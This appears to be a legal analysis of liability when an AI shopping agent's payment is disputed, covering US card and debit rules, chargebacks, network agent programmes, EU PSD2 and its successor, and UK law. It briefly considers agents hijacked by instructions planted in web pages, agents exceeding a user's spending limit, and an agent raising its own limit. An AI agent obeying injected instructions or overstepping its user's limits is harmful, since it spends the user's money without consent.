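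Regulation Z's wording also fits a hijacked agent better than Regulation E's does. Regulation E's comment on fraud covers someone who obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. Regulation Z's comment on credit cards also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by those means. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page may never see the card number, but has arguably initiated a transaction through fraud.

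| Case | Bank account or debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A: $900 non-refundable ticket | The user probably bears the loss | The user probably bears the loss, but has a better argument if the airline knew of the limit |
| B: hijacked agent pays a stranger | The bank probably bears the loss above $50 | The issuer probably bears it, on firmer legal ground |
| C: theft from the agent provider | The bank bears the loss above $50, or less of it if the user reports late | The issuer usually bears all of it |
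| D: user denies ordering a $380 ticket | The user loses if the bank proves the order or the furnishing | The user loses if the issuer proves the order, or that the user let the agent buy things |

These results are only between the user and the user's bank. A chargeback may then move the bank's share to the merchant.

### Goods "not accepted" or "not delivered as agreed"

Goodwin explains that the Truth in Lending Act lets credit card users dispute even a purchase they authorised, if they did not accept the goods or services or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, although the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, notes that some debit card companies offer more than the law requires.

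The user must report the error within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles or 90 days, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs. Meanwhile, the user may withhold the disputed amount.

These rights fit case A poorly, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered. The ticket differs from what the user asked the agent to buy, but the airline never received that request. To show that the ticket was not "as agreed", the user would have to argue that the agent had no power to agree to it, which again raises the question of apparent authority. A user who rejects the ticket on first seeing it might instead claim that it was "not accepted". Goodwin expects some consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice to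 claim a failure of acceptance or delivery.

A cardholder can also raise against the issuer most of their claims against the merchant, but not tort claims (claims for wrongs such as negligence). The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. In general, the purchase must exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of their home. The claim can't exceed what the cardholder still owes for the purchase. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.

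According to the CFPB's comment, this right "merely preserves" claims against the merchant, so it adds nothing if the airline did nothing wrong. It also does not make the issuer responsible for an agent provider that only chose the ticket, because the provider did not sell anything on the card. If the provider instead sells the ticket itself and charges the card as the merchant, the user could raise the provider's broken promise to stay under $400 directly against the issuer.

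### How a chargeback works

Suppose the user in case A sees the $900 charge in a banking app and disputes it. Visa's *Merchant Dispute Resolution Best Practices* (2019) describes the main steps, and two payment companies give details about the money and timing.

1. The user disputes the charge with the issuer. Visa usually allows 120 days, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)*, from a company that sells dispute services to merchants.
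2. The issuer chooses a dispute condition, a code for the type of complaint, and sends the dispute to the airline's acquirer or processor.
3. The processor notifies the airline and takes the disputed money from its account, usually within a few days, as Adyen's *Visa chargebacks* explains.
4. The airline either accepts the loss or submits evidence against the dispute. Visa allows 30 days for each response, but processors set earlier deadlines.
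5. If the two sides still disagree, one of them can take the dispute to arbitration. The time limit for filing is 10 days.

The dispute code determines what the airline has to disprove. Visa's condition 10.4 covers fraud in purchases made without the physical card, where the cardholder denies taking part. Condition 13.3 covers goods or services that are defective or do not match the merchant's description.

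Under condition 10.4, the airline can try to show that the user took part in the purchase. Visa tightened this condition in April 2023 to combat false fraud claims. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) explains that a dispute fails if the merchant's evidence supports the conclusion that "the cardholder (or authorized person)" participated. One accepted method is to compare the disputed purchase with the same customer's earlier ones. According to Chargeflow, at least two details must match, including either the IP address or the device.

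This method suits a person who shops from the same laptop every month. An AI agent that runs in a data centre may show the airline the provider's internet address, which matches nothing in the user's history. Thousands of other users may share that address, so even a match would reveal little about this user. The passenger's name and email address are better evidence, but they don't settle the dispute if the user admits using the agent and only denies authorising the $900 purchase. Evidora (2026), a vendor in the dispute business, says merchants often have plenty of evidence that an agent acted but none that a human authorised it.

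The airline should win a dispute under Condition 13.3, because the ticket matched the airline's description. Its no-refund policy isn't a defence, since Visa warns merchants in *Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.3* that their return policies have no bearing on this type of dispute. If the user instead cancels the flight and asks for a refund, the seller's refund terms do matter. When a resale site sold the trip, the site's terms apply instead of the airline's (Visa, 2020).

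No public Visa or Mastercard dispute code covers an agent that misunderstood its user, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, by the web-agent company TinyFish. TinyFish also finds that the dispute file has no place for the user's instructions or the agent's reasons for its choice. The issuer therefore has to describe an agent's mistake as either fraud or a problem with what was bought, even though it may be neither.

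### 3-D Secure and zero liability

A merchant can protect itself against fraud disputes by using 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for checking an online shopper's identity. The merchant sends the card issuer information about the purchase and the shopper's device before asking it to approve the payment. The issuer can analyse up to 150 pieces of data, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. The shopper notices nothing unless something looks unusual, in which case the issuer asks for a code or a fingerprint.

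Once the issuer has authenticated the shopper, it generally bears the loss if the cardholder later reports fraud. This liability shift, similar in principle to the one for chip cards in shops, puts the loss on the company that judged the shopper's identity and gives merchants a reason to request authentication. It does not apply to complaints about what the merchant sold, so the airline still has to answer a dispute under condition 13.3.

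AI agents often fail this check. FBT Gibbons describes how the issuer's system detects a data centre address and no human typing, so it requires further proof. The agent can't receive a text message or provide a fingerprint, so the payment times out. A merchant that wants the sale may have to skip 3-D Secure and accept the fraud risk.

The card networks prefer passkeys, which are credentials on the user's phone unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The user can approve the instruction with a passkey before the agent starts shopping. Visa announced in October 2025 that it would close one of its 3-D Secure programmes in September 2026 as it moved to such methods.

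In case A, if the $900 purchase was authenticated and the user calls it fraud, the liability shift prevents the issuer from recovering the money from the airline. The issuer can refund the user at its own expense, or hold the user liable for a purchase that broke only the user's own instructions to the agent. It can also treat the complaint as a dispute about the ticket, in which case the airline may pay. An issuer unsure of the facts has a financial reason to treat it that way.

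Visa and Mastercard also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised charges, which removes even the $50. Visa's rulebook (2024) includes its promise in the rules for issuers. Visa's US policy excludes certain commercial cards and anonymous prepaid cards, while Mastercard expects cardholders to take reasonable care and report problems promptly. More importantly for AI agents, neither promise covers a purchase within the authority the user gave, even if the user regrets it.

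### What the networks' agent programmes require

Visa Intelligent Commerce began in 2025 and is open only to approved participants. Visa's instructions for developers require a company to register its agent with Visa, obtain certification and use Visa's token and passkey services. Each token is specific to one agent and one user. The user authenticates an instruction, and the agent provider then records it with Visa and can update or cancel it.

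Visa gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100. In *Security and Trust*, it promises to compare every agent purchase with the user's limits in real time. Like the spending cap on a token, this check is less useful for conditions such as "refundable", because a payment message does not normally include the fare rules.

Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and released it in October 2025. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent sends the merchant three signed pieces of information under the protocol. The first shows that the network has approved the agent, the second links the agent to a consumer, and the third protects the payment details from alteration. A merchant that receives these has a better record for a later dispute than one that sees only an anonymous browser.

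*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's express rules on agents to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, the platform that lets users order through agents must authenticate users' instructions, enforce limits that reflect what users delegated, and keep records of each transaction. TinyFish adds that the order confirmation must be kept for 120 days. That is as long as the usual period for starting a dispute, so a record deleted when the 120 days end could be gone before the airline has to respond. The confirmation also shows only what the agent bought, while a dispute over case A depends on what the user asked for.

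By July 2026, more than 30 European issuers and four merchants were taking part in live purchases under Visa's programme. Visa reports that passkeys secured every purchase. In the United States, Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June that lets agents in OpenAI's models pay with tokens, as American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reported.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on approved agents and special tokens. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants that they can deal with any certified agent, whichever AI platform it comes from. But FBT Gibbons found in 2026 that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents. Mastercard was instead setting conditions through Agent Pay and its merchant framework. A disputed purchase therefore has to fit older rules about stored cards, authentication and chargebacks.

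### Who pays when an approved agent makes a mistake

Visa's new rules appear to make the user bear the loss from an agent's mistakes. As TinyFish quotes them, the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and users must acknowledge this responsibility. If the quotation is complete, the user in case A would probably lose a fraud dispute against the airline, because the network treats the $900 purchase as the user's own.

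Evidora reports that Visa has also confirmed that zero liability applies to payments by AI agents. The two positions can be consistent. A thief who steals a token in case C is not the user's agent, so zero liability can cover the theft while the user remains responsible for the agent's own mistakes. It is less clear which rule covers a hijacked agent, because the purchase comes from the user's real agent but on a stranger's orders.

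Visa's rule can't reduce a user's rights under federal law. Its rulebook governs the banks and other companies in its system, and the Truth in Lending Act limits the user's liability for unauthorised use regardless of the network's rules. The user's acknowledgement could still be useful evidence for the issuer, because someone who has agreed to be responsible for an agent's purchases will find it harder to argue that the agent had no authority to make them.

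American Express made a more generous offer in April 2026, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection, under which it would cover certain mistakes by registered agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection is for US credit cards that the company itself issues. The agent must send American Express a purchase request that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase deviates from that request, the cardholder must first try to return it where possible. American Express will then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake directly caused.

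The $900 ticket appears to qualify, because anyone can check a price limit and a refund condition. A request for the "best" flight or a "really nice" hotel may not qualify, since American Express can refuse claims about subjective wishes. Goodwin's passenger with a one-hour connection would also have difficulty qualifying, because the ticket met every condition the passenger stated. In case D, the authenticated request would show that the user ordered the $380 ticket, so there would be no mistake to cover.

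This arrangement puts the loss on a company that can influence the agent. American Express decides which agents to register, could remove one that makes too many mistakes, and can insist on precise requests. Those conditions also limit the offer, since most agents on the market may never meet them. At the announcement, American Express described the protection as a future benefit and was still working on the specification for registering agents. It had not published the full terms, and it reserved the right to change them at any time. Fortune (2026) reported then that relatively few people were using AI agents to shop, so a promise to pay for the agents' mistakes would have cost little at first.

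The protection covers cardholders, not merchants. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, points out that it leaves open which losses the merchant must bear when the dispute concerns an agent's behaviour. Suresh leads work on AI agents at Worldpay, a processor that serves merchants, and wants the networks to create a liability shift for merchants. Existing rules protect a merchant against most fraud claims if the agent used a properly authenticated token, but no comparable rule yet covers disputes over an agent's misunderstanding. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for card payments, has set up a task force on agents.

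### How the airline can pay for the $900 mistake

The airline is most exposed to loss when an agent types a stored card number into an ordinary browser. The airline takes the agent for a normal customer, skips 3-D Secure to avoid losing the sale, and issues the $900 ticket. The user then truthfully tells the issuer, "I never agreed to this purchase." The issuer refunds the user and files a fraud dispute under condition 10.4, and the processor takes the $900 from the airline.

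To get the money back, the airline must show that the user or an authorised person took part. But it has never seen the user's conversation with the agent, and the agent provider has no obvious duty to share it. If the airline can't persuade the issuer or win at arbitration, it loses the $900 and perhaps also the chance to sell the seat to someone else. The user gets a refund that Regulation Z might not have required. The regulation allows issuers to give such refunds, and when the chargeback succeeds, the refund costs the issuer nothing.

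An authenticated token would give the airline a good defence to the fraud claim, but the cardholder could still dispute the ticket itself. Suresh believes that merchants can often win disputes over unwanted goods, but that fighting each one has a cost. Suresh calls the result a coin flip when there is no signed mandate, and says issuers tend to favour the cardholder.

The cost of contesting a dispute matters most for small purchases. Suppose contesting takes $40 of staff time and the merchant wins half the time. The airline should contest the $900 charge, because it would recover $450 on average. A shop whose customer's agent bought the wrong $60 headphones would recover only $30 on average, so it is better off accepting the loss. Many merchants will therefore bear the loss from agents' small mistakes even if the rules favor them.

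Merchants also have to keep their dispute rates down. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* explains that Visa tracks a ratio that combines fraud reports and disputes. Goodwin warns that processors may penalise or drop a merchant with too many chargebacks. A merchant can avoid that risk by refunding the customer before a dispute begins, but then it bears the loss from the agent's mistake.

The networks have reasons for starting with the merchant. Visa's guidance on condition 13.3 treats the merchant of record, the business whose name is on the charge, as responsible for resolving the complaint. That business described the product, received the money and can issue a refund. Shoppers who can reverse a bad purchase are also more willing to buy from unfamiliar shops, which benefits honest merchants. Merchants can transfer the risk of fraud to issuers by authenticating the shopper. Visa has also accepted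 that the balance between issuers and merchants can be wrong, since one stated aim of its 2023 change was to share the cost of cardholders' behaviour more evenly between them.

This argument is strong when a shop sells defective headphones, because the shop chose the supplier and wrote the description. It is much weaker when an airline accurately describes a ticket and an agent ignores its user's spending limit. The airline could require human approval for expensive orders, but it can't tell which orders exceed a limit it has never seen. The agent provider knew the limit but usually isn't part of the chargeback process. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to transfer this risk to the agent platform, while smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so.

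The result is better if the agent provider is the merchant of record, because the user's $900 dispute then goes to the company that can fix the agent as well as issue the refund. But a provider that wants to avoid chargebacks can leave the airline as the merchant of record, so that the provider's name does not appear on the card statement.

### Payments without a card network

An agent can also pay outside the card system. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a payment method from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay websites in stablecoins. These are digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency such as the dollar. An x402 payment settles at once and has no chargeback process. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transfers, but most do so only when a government or law enforcement agency asks. If the agent buys the $900 ticket this way, the airline keeps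 the money unless it chooses to refund it or the user wins a separate legal claim.

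## The European Union and the United Kingdom: PSD2 and its successors

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers bank transfers, debit cards and credit cards. Member states have applied it since January 2018. The United Kingdom copied it into the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which it kept after leaving the EU. The official consolidated text, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2015), contains no furnishing exclusion and no condition about benefit, so a user who connects an AI agent to an account does not lose protection just by doing so. The main question is whether the payer consented. However, a European user who is seriously careless can lose the whole amount, whereas such carelessness does not affect a user's liability under Regulation E.

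Now suppose the user who wants the flight lives in Paris, so the limit is €400 and the ticket in case A costs €900.

### What the payer consented to

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the bank agree on the form of consent, such as a PIN or a tap in an app. According to Better Regulation's *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent*, the payer can also consent through the payee or through a payment initiation service provider, a licensed firm that sends payment orders to the payer's bank.

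Consent can cover "a series of payment transactions", so an agent does not necessarily need fresh consent for every purchase. Direct debits already work this way. A household that sets one up with an electricity supplier agrees who may collect the money but not how much. With an AI agent, the user may know neither the payee nor the amount in advance. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent with instructions to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. It is much easier to check afterwards whether an invoice matched than whether a journey booked by an agent was the cheapest that suited the user's preferences.

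In case A, the bank would argue that the user consented by letting the agent place orders, that the agent placed this one in the agreed way, and that nobody told the bank about the €400 limit. The user would answer that Article 64 requires consent to the payment itself, and that someone who says "under €400" has not consented to €900. PSD2 does not settle the point, and national law decides when a representative's act binds the person represented. The user's reading seems closer to the text, which lets the payer and the bank agree only on how the payer will express consent. But it would make the bank refund a payment that it had no reason to question.

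A bank might try to prevent this argument with a contract term that treats every order from a connected agent as the customer's own. The term could fail, because PSD2 forbids terms that depart from its rules to the customer's detriment and EU consumer law makes unfair terms unenforceable. It would still be more likely to hold up than similar terms in the United States, because Article 64 of PSD2 expressly lets the contract set the form of consent.

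Consent under PSD2 concerns the payment, not every detail of the purchase. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €390, the payment goes to an airline and is within the user's limit, so it is probably authorised. The user's complaint is about the fare. EU and UK consumer law lets people cancel most online orders, though not flights, within 14 days without giving a reason, so for many other purchases the user would not need to dispute the payment. For example, a shopper whose agent bought the wrong €60 headphones can send them back.

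### What the bank has to prove

When a user denies authorising a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. A record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The word "necessarily" allows a court to find a good record convincing.

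AI agents make such records less convincing. In case D, the bank can show that the user's agent paid an airline €380 with a valid token, but that is consistent with both the user's story and the bank's. Proof that the user connected the card, which might be enough for a US bank, shows only that the user let the agent make some payments. This is still useful evidence, because people who connect a shopping agent usually want it to buy things, but a court could reasonably ask to see the user's instruction to the agent.

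### Refunds by the next business day

If a payment was unauthorised, Article 73 requires the bank to refund it by the end of the business day after the user reports it, much sooner than under Regulation E. The user must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

The only exception is for a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect the user of fraud and reports them to the national authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in October 2026 that a bank that suspects only gross negligence must still pay first and then prove the negligence to get the money back (*Payment services*, 2026).

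A bank can still refuse a refund by arguing that the user authorised the payment, because Article 73 covers only unauthorised payments. In case A, the bank will therefore probably argue first that the user consented, and then that the user was careless.

### Sharing a password with an agent

Article 74 limits the payer's share of the loss from an unauthorised payment to €50 (£35 in the UK) when the means of payment was lost, stolen or misused. The payer owes nothing if they could not have detected the theft before the payment, which will usually be true when a thief breaks into an agent provider's servers. But a payer who fails in their duties intentionally or through gross negligence bears the entire loss. Those duties include taking all reasonable steps to keep passwords and PINs safe.

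Gross negligence is more than an ordinary mistake. The directive's preamble gives the example of keeping a PIN beside the card in a form that others can easily read. A user who gives a bank password to a well-known AI agent may have been much more careful than that. But because the user disclosed the password on purpose, the bank could argue that the breach was intentional and avoid the question of negligence.

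A user who gives the password to a licensed payment initiation service has not broken any duty, because PSD2 provides for the use of these services and, under its preamble, banks' security terms should not prevent it. The user's defence is much weaker if the agent provider has no licence and the bank's terms prohibit sharing passwords. If the agent uses a token instead, this problem does not arise, since the user never reveals a secret.

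The user's carelessness must also have caused the loss. For example, a user who pastes a password into a chat with an agent has not caused the theft of a card that the agent never had.

### Whether an agent can pass strong customer authentication

Article 97 generally requires strong customer authentication when a payer makes an electronic payment. For an online payment, the authentication must also produce a code that works for only one amount and one payee. Suppose the user approves "a refundable flight under €400" with a face scan at 9 a.m., and the agent finds a ticket at 3 p.m. Nobody knew the airline or the price at 9 a.m., so the scan could not have produced the required code.

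The bank could ask the user to approve the payment at 3 p.m. That would probably have prevented the loss in case A, because the user would have seen the €900 price. But the agent would then be unable to pay while its user was asleep or in a meeting.

An agent could complete the check alone if it had the user's PIN and could read the codes on the user's phone. But PSD2 defines the first factor as something "only the user knows", and a PIN in an agent's memory no longer fits that definition.

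Under the technical standards for PSD2, banks can skip the check for payees on the user's trusted list, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payments of up to €30. They can also skip it for low-risk payments of up to €500 if their fraud rates are low enough. An agent's repeat grocery orders could often qualify for an exemption. The €900 ticket is too expensive for the low-risk exemption.

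If the payer's bank did not require strong customer authentication for an unauthorised payment, the payer bears no loss, even after gross negligence, unless the payer committed fraud. A user who gave an agent both the PIN and the codes can't expect this protection, because the bank did require authentication and the user defeated it. If the merchant or its bank failed to accept strong customer authentication, it must compensate the payer's bank.

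Merchants can already collect some payments, such as subscriptions, without authenticating the payer again. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, accepts this when the payer authenticated a mandate in advance and does nothing to trigger each later payment. A purchase by an AI agent fits these conditions less well because the agent acts for the payer, so its click at the airline's checkout looks like the payer's own. The agent provider has a better case for collecting the price under a mandate if it sells the ticket itself.

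### Refunds when the price is a surprise

PSD2 also gives payers a right with no close equivalent in Regulation E. Under Article 76, a payer can recover an *authorised* payment initiated by or through the payee if two conditions hold:

- the authorisation did not specify the exact amount, and
- the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

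In a typical case, a hotel charges a guest's card after checkout for far more than the guest expected. The payer has eight weeks to request a refund and must prove both conditions if the bank asks. The refund covers the full amount.

Case A fits these conditions well if the user paid the airline by card. The user set a maximum rather than an exact amount, and €900 is more than twice that maximum. The bank would reply that the first condition fails because the agent authorised exactly €900 at checkout. But to rely on the checkout, the bank has to show that the agent's click expressed the user's consent to €900, which is the point in dispute. If it relies instead on the user's original instruction, the first condition is met, because that instruction contained no exact amount. The bank avoids the loss only if national law treats the agent's click as the user's own despite the limit.

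Article 76 doesn't cover a non-refundable €390 ticket, because the amount was within the user's expectations. It also excludes bank transfers that the payer initiates, including those sent through a payment initiation service. Where it does apply, the user's bank, rather than the agent provider, gives the refund and may then try to recover the money from the airline under the card network's rules.

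### When the agent provider needs a licence

An agent provider can be liable under payment law if it is a payment initiation service. The law firm Ashurst asks whether a company whose agent starts payments through open banking would need a licence to provide that service. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says that in the UK a system that only stores card details or passes them to a merchant may not need a licence, while one that initiates payments for users or holds their money in a wallet may be providing a regulated service.

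Suppose the agent sends a bank transfer of €900 to the airline, and the agent's provider is licensed. The user claims a refund from the bank, which must pay by the next business day if the payment was unauthorised. The bank can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. The provider must prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authenticated and no fault in its service affected the payment. PSD2 also prohibits the provider from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment, and requires it to hold insurance or a similar guarantee.

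This puts the loss on the company best able to make the agent stop at €400 and to log the instruction. The user does not have to sue anyone, and the bank has a statutory claim against an insured company. A provider could still argue that its agent never "changed" a payment, since the user had not chosen one. That argument is weaker when the user set a clear price limit.

None of this applies if the provider has no licence and needs none. The bank's claim against it depends on contract or general law, and often there is no contract between them. An agent that types a card number into the airline's website can therefore cause the same €900 loss without exposing its provider to the same liability. If the provider uses a licensed partner to send the payments, the partner would owe the bank compensation and would have to recover it from the provider under their agreement.

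### The four cases under current law

These results assume that the user reports the problem at once. They are predictions, since no statute or regulation mentioned above deals specifically with AI agents.

| Case | Who probably bears the loss in the EU and UK | Difference from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A: €900 non-refundable ticket | The bank at first, if the user paid by card and has proof of the limit. The user, if the agent had the user's bank password and codes | A US user probably bears the full loss whichever method the agent used |
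| B: hijacked agent pays a stranger | The bank, usually for the full amount | A US bank can leave the user with up to $50 |
| C: theft from the agent provider | The bank, unless the user had carelessly shared everything needed to pay | In the US, sharing the password carelessly does not increase the user's share |
| D: user denies ordering a €380 ticket | The bank, unless it can prove the order | A US bank may need to prove only that the user connected the card |

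In case A, a user without a record of the €400 limit cannot easily show that €900 was unexpected. If the agent made a bank transfer through a licensed provider, the user's claim depends on whether their consent included the limit. If it did, the provider would probably bear the loss.

In case B, the user never consented to pay the stranger. The bank could again compare the hijacked agent to a deceived person, because under PSD2 a deceived person's payment is usually authorised and the payer has no right to a refund. As in the United States, the comparison is weak when the agent obeyed hidden commands.

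In case C, a stolen password is often not enough by itself, because the thief also needs a second factor. If the bank allows the payment without one, the bank bears the loss. A careless user risks bearing the loss mainly when the agent provider also held the codes or controlled a registered device.

In Case D, a dishonest user has a better chance of success under these rules than under US law. The rules also give banks a good reason to demand proper records before working with an agent. If the provider is a licensed payment initiation service, part of the burden of proof falls on the company that had the conversation with the user.

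### What the new EU regulation changes

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to replace most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, without separate national versions. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the final compromise text.

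The Council's voting records show that it adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reported that Parliament had scheduled its final vote for 14 December and that the regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* described a gradual start, between 18 and 21 months after publication. On either account, most of the rules are unlikely to apply before mid-2028.

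The articles on authorisation, proof and refunds do not mention AI agents, but several would affect them. Under Article 49, a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. This wording greatly helps the user in case B, because an outsider who plants instructions in a web page has at least modified what the agent does. A bank could still argue that the outsider modified the agent's behaviour, not the transaction.

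The new regulation also makes the burden of proof heavier. PSD2 requires the bank to prove that a payment was authenticated, while Article 55 of the new regulation requires it to prove that the payment was *authorised*. A licensed payment initiation service must prove the same for its part of the process. Before deciding against the user, the bank must ask what happened, and it may not demand information that the user can't reasonably be expected to have, which would often include an agent provider's internal log.

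In return, Article 56 allows a bank to delay the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence. This reverses the practical effect of the October 2026 ruling. If a user gave an agent a password, the bank would have an obvious reason to delay the refund.

The change on spending limits may be the most useful for case A. Article 51 requires banks to let customers set a maximum for each means of payment, per transaction or over a period. The bank must refuse any payment above it. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless the customer has changed that delay, and the bank must notify the customer immediately. If an agent tried to raise its own limit, its user would therefore have some time to intervene. If an agent's token counts as a separate payment instrument, the user could give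 the agent a €400 limit and keep a higher one for personal shopping.

Article 65 makes banks more responsible for payments to fraudsters. A bank that has objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it does not, the payer bears no loss unless the payer committed fraud. The bank must prove that it followed the rule. Being unusual is not enough to make a payment suspicious, which should help honest users whose agents shop quickly or at odd hours.

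### Fake banks and online platforms

Article 59 of the new regulation also creates a refund right for consumers manipulated by someone posing as their bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel attributed to it. The consumer must notify the bank and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay the refund or justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence.

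This right covers little of what can go wrong with an AI agent. The Portugal Brief notes that it excludes criminals who pose as relatives, couriers or police officers. It would also exclude someone who poses as an AI company. If a message that falsely claims to be from the bank deceives the agent and the user never sees it, the bank could argue that nobody manipulated the *consumer*. The user would then do better to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

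Under Articles 59a and 59b, large online platforms and search engines must help prevent fraud by setting up channels for exchanging information with banks, warning their users about new scams, and checking whether companies that advertise financial services are authorised. The articles do not require platforms to refund victims. They would apply to an agent provider only if it also ran a platform or search engine of that size.

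Article 58 makes technical service providers that serve merchants or banks liable, up to the amount of the payment, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. A provider that serves only the payer would normally fall outside it.

Some agent providers may also fall outside the regulation because of its exclusion for commercial agents. The exclusion covers payments through someone whose agreement allows them to negotiate or conclude purchases for only the payer or only the payee. A provider that acts only for shoppers might try to use it, but one that also acts for the shops could not. The EBA is due to write guidelines on the exclusion, and its interpretation could determine which AI companies have the duties of a bank or payment firm.

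### The United Kingdom's scam refunds and credit card rules

The new EU regulation will not apply in the UK, but British users already have broader protection against scams because banks must refund most victims who were tricked into authorising a bank transfer. Freshfields explains that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000, and suggests that regulators might use a similar approach for AI agents.

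The split makes some sense when an agent is hijacked. The receiving bank opened the swindler's account and may be able to close it or freeze the money, while the sending bank may notice the unfamiliar payee. Even if a court decided that the user had authorised the payment in case B, the user could argue for a refund under the scam rules. The split makes much less sense for the €900 ticket. The airline's bank only received money for an honest business, and the agent provider, which could have prevented the mistake, would pay nothing.

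Credit cards in the UK also come under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Section 83 generally protects borrowers from losses when another person uses their credit, unless that person was acting as their agent or the law treats them as such. As in US credit card law, this raises the question of whether software can be an agent. Section 75 makes the card issuer liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on many purchases over £100. Like the US right to raise claims against the merchant, it adds little in case A.

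### What the UK government has asked

In July 2026 HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, began a review of the Payment Services Regulations. Its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the regulations predate the development of AI and may not fully allow for AI agents. Question 15 is whether the rules on authentication, consent, and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The document does not propose an answer on liability. It does not address, for example, whether a user has authorised a purchase if the agent exceeds a limit in the user's instruction.

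The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) that the government wanted to address the legal questions as a priority. The firm's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* predicts new rules on consent and calls for a clear allocation of losses, whether from error, hallucination (something false that the AI model made up) or fraud.

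The UK government has already committed to revoking the detailed rules on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's main payments regulator, can write rules based more on results. The FCA could then accept an approval given at 9 a.m. for a purchase made at 3 p.m., provided that fraud stayed low. But if the FCA relaxes the authentication requirement without keeping the rule that frees payers from loss when a bank does not require strong authentication, some of the risk will move from banks to users. The consultation asks which consumer rights should remain in legislation and which the FCA should control.

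In May 2026, Freshfields found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. The FCA has so far offered more practical help through its "Supercharged Sandbox", where companies can test AI products. The Treasury reports a record number of applications for the sandbox's second group.

The Treasury's plans for open banking may matter more for AI agents than its general question about them. It intends to give payment initiation services a right to use variable recurring payments, which let a customer approve a series of payments of different amounts. One option would require banks to let such a service lodge a mandate for the whole series. If the mandate contained the €400 limit, the bank could reject the €900 payment before any money left the account. The Treasury has not decided how far the right should extend, or whether a mandate could cover merchants the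 customer had not chosen in advance.

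## What courts and agencies decided about people and programs that spent too much

As of early December 2026, no court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have decided who bears the loss when a user disputes an AI agent's payment. Many of these losses are too small to sue over. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The first judge to hear such a case will have to reason from older disputes, mostly about people who overspent with someone else's card.

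### Lending a card with a spending limit

The closest American precedent for the $900 ticket in case A is nearly fifty years old. Robert Martin gave an American Express card to a business colleague, E. L. McBride, for their joint venture. Martin said he had told McBride not to charge more than $500. The next bill was for about $5,300, according to Quimbee's summary of *Martin v. American Express, Inc.* Martin refused to pay, arguing that McBride's use was unauthorised and that federal law therefore capped his loss at $50.

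The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals ruled for American Express in 1978. Martin had given McBride apparent authority to use the card by voluntarily handing it over, and the merchants didn't know about the $500 limit. Martin's letter asking American Express to keep the account's total charges below $1,000 did not help him either. A Louisiana court found the Alabama decision persuasive in *Cities Service Co. v. Pailet* (1984), and courts in Ohio, Washington and Wisconsin adopted the same reasoning.

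If a court treated an AI agent like McBride, the user in case A would owe the full $900. The user supplied the card, and the $400 limit was an instruction that the airline never saw.

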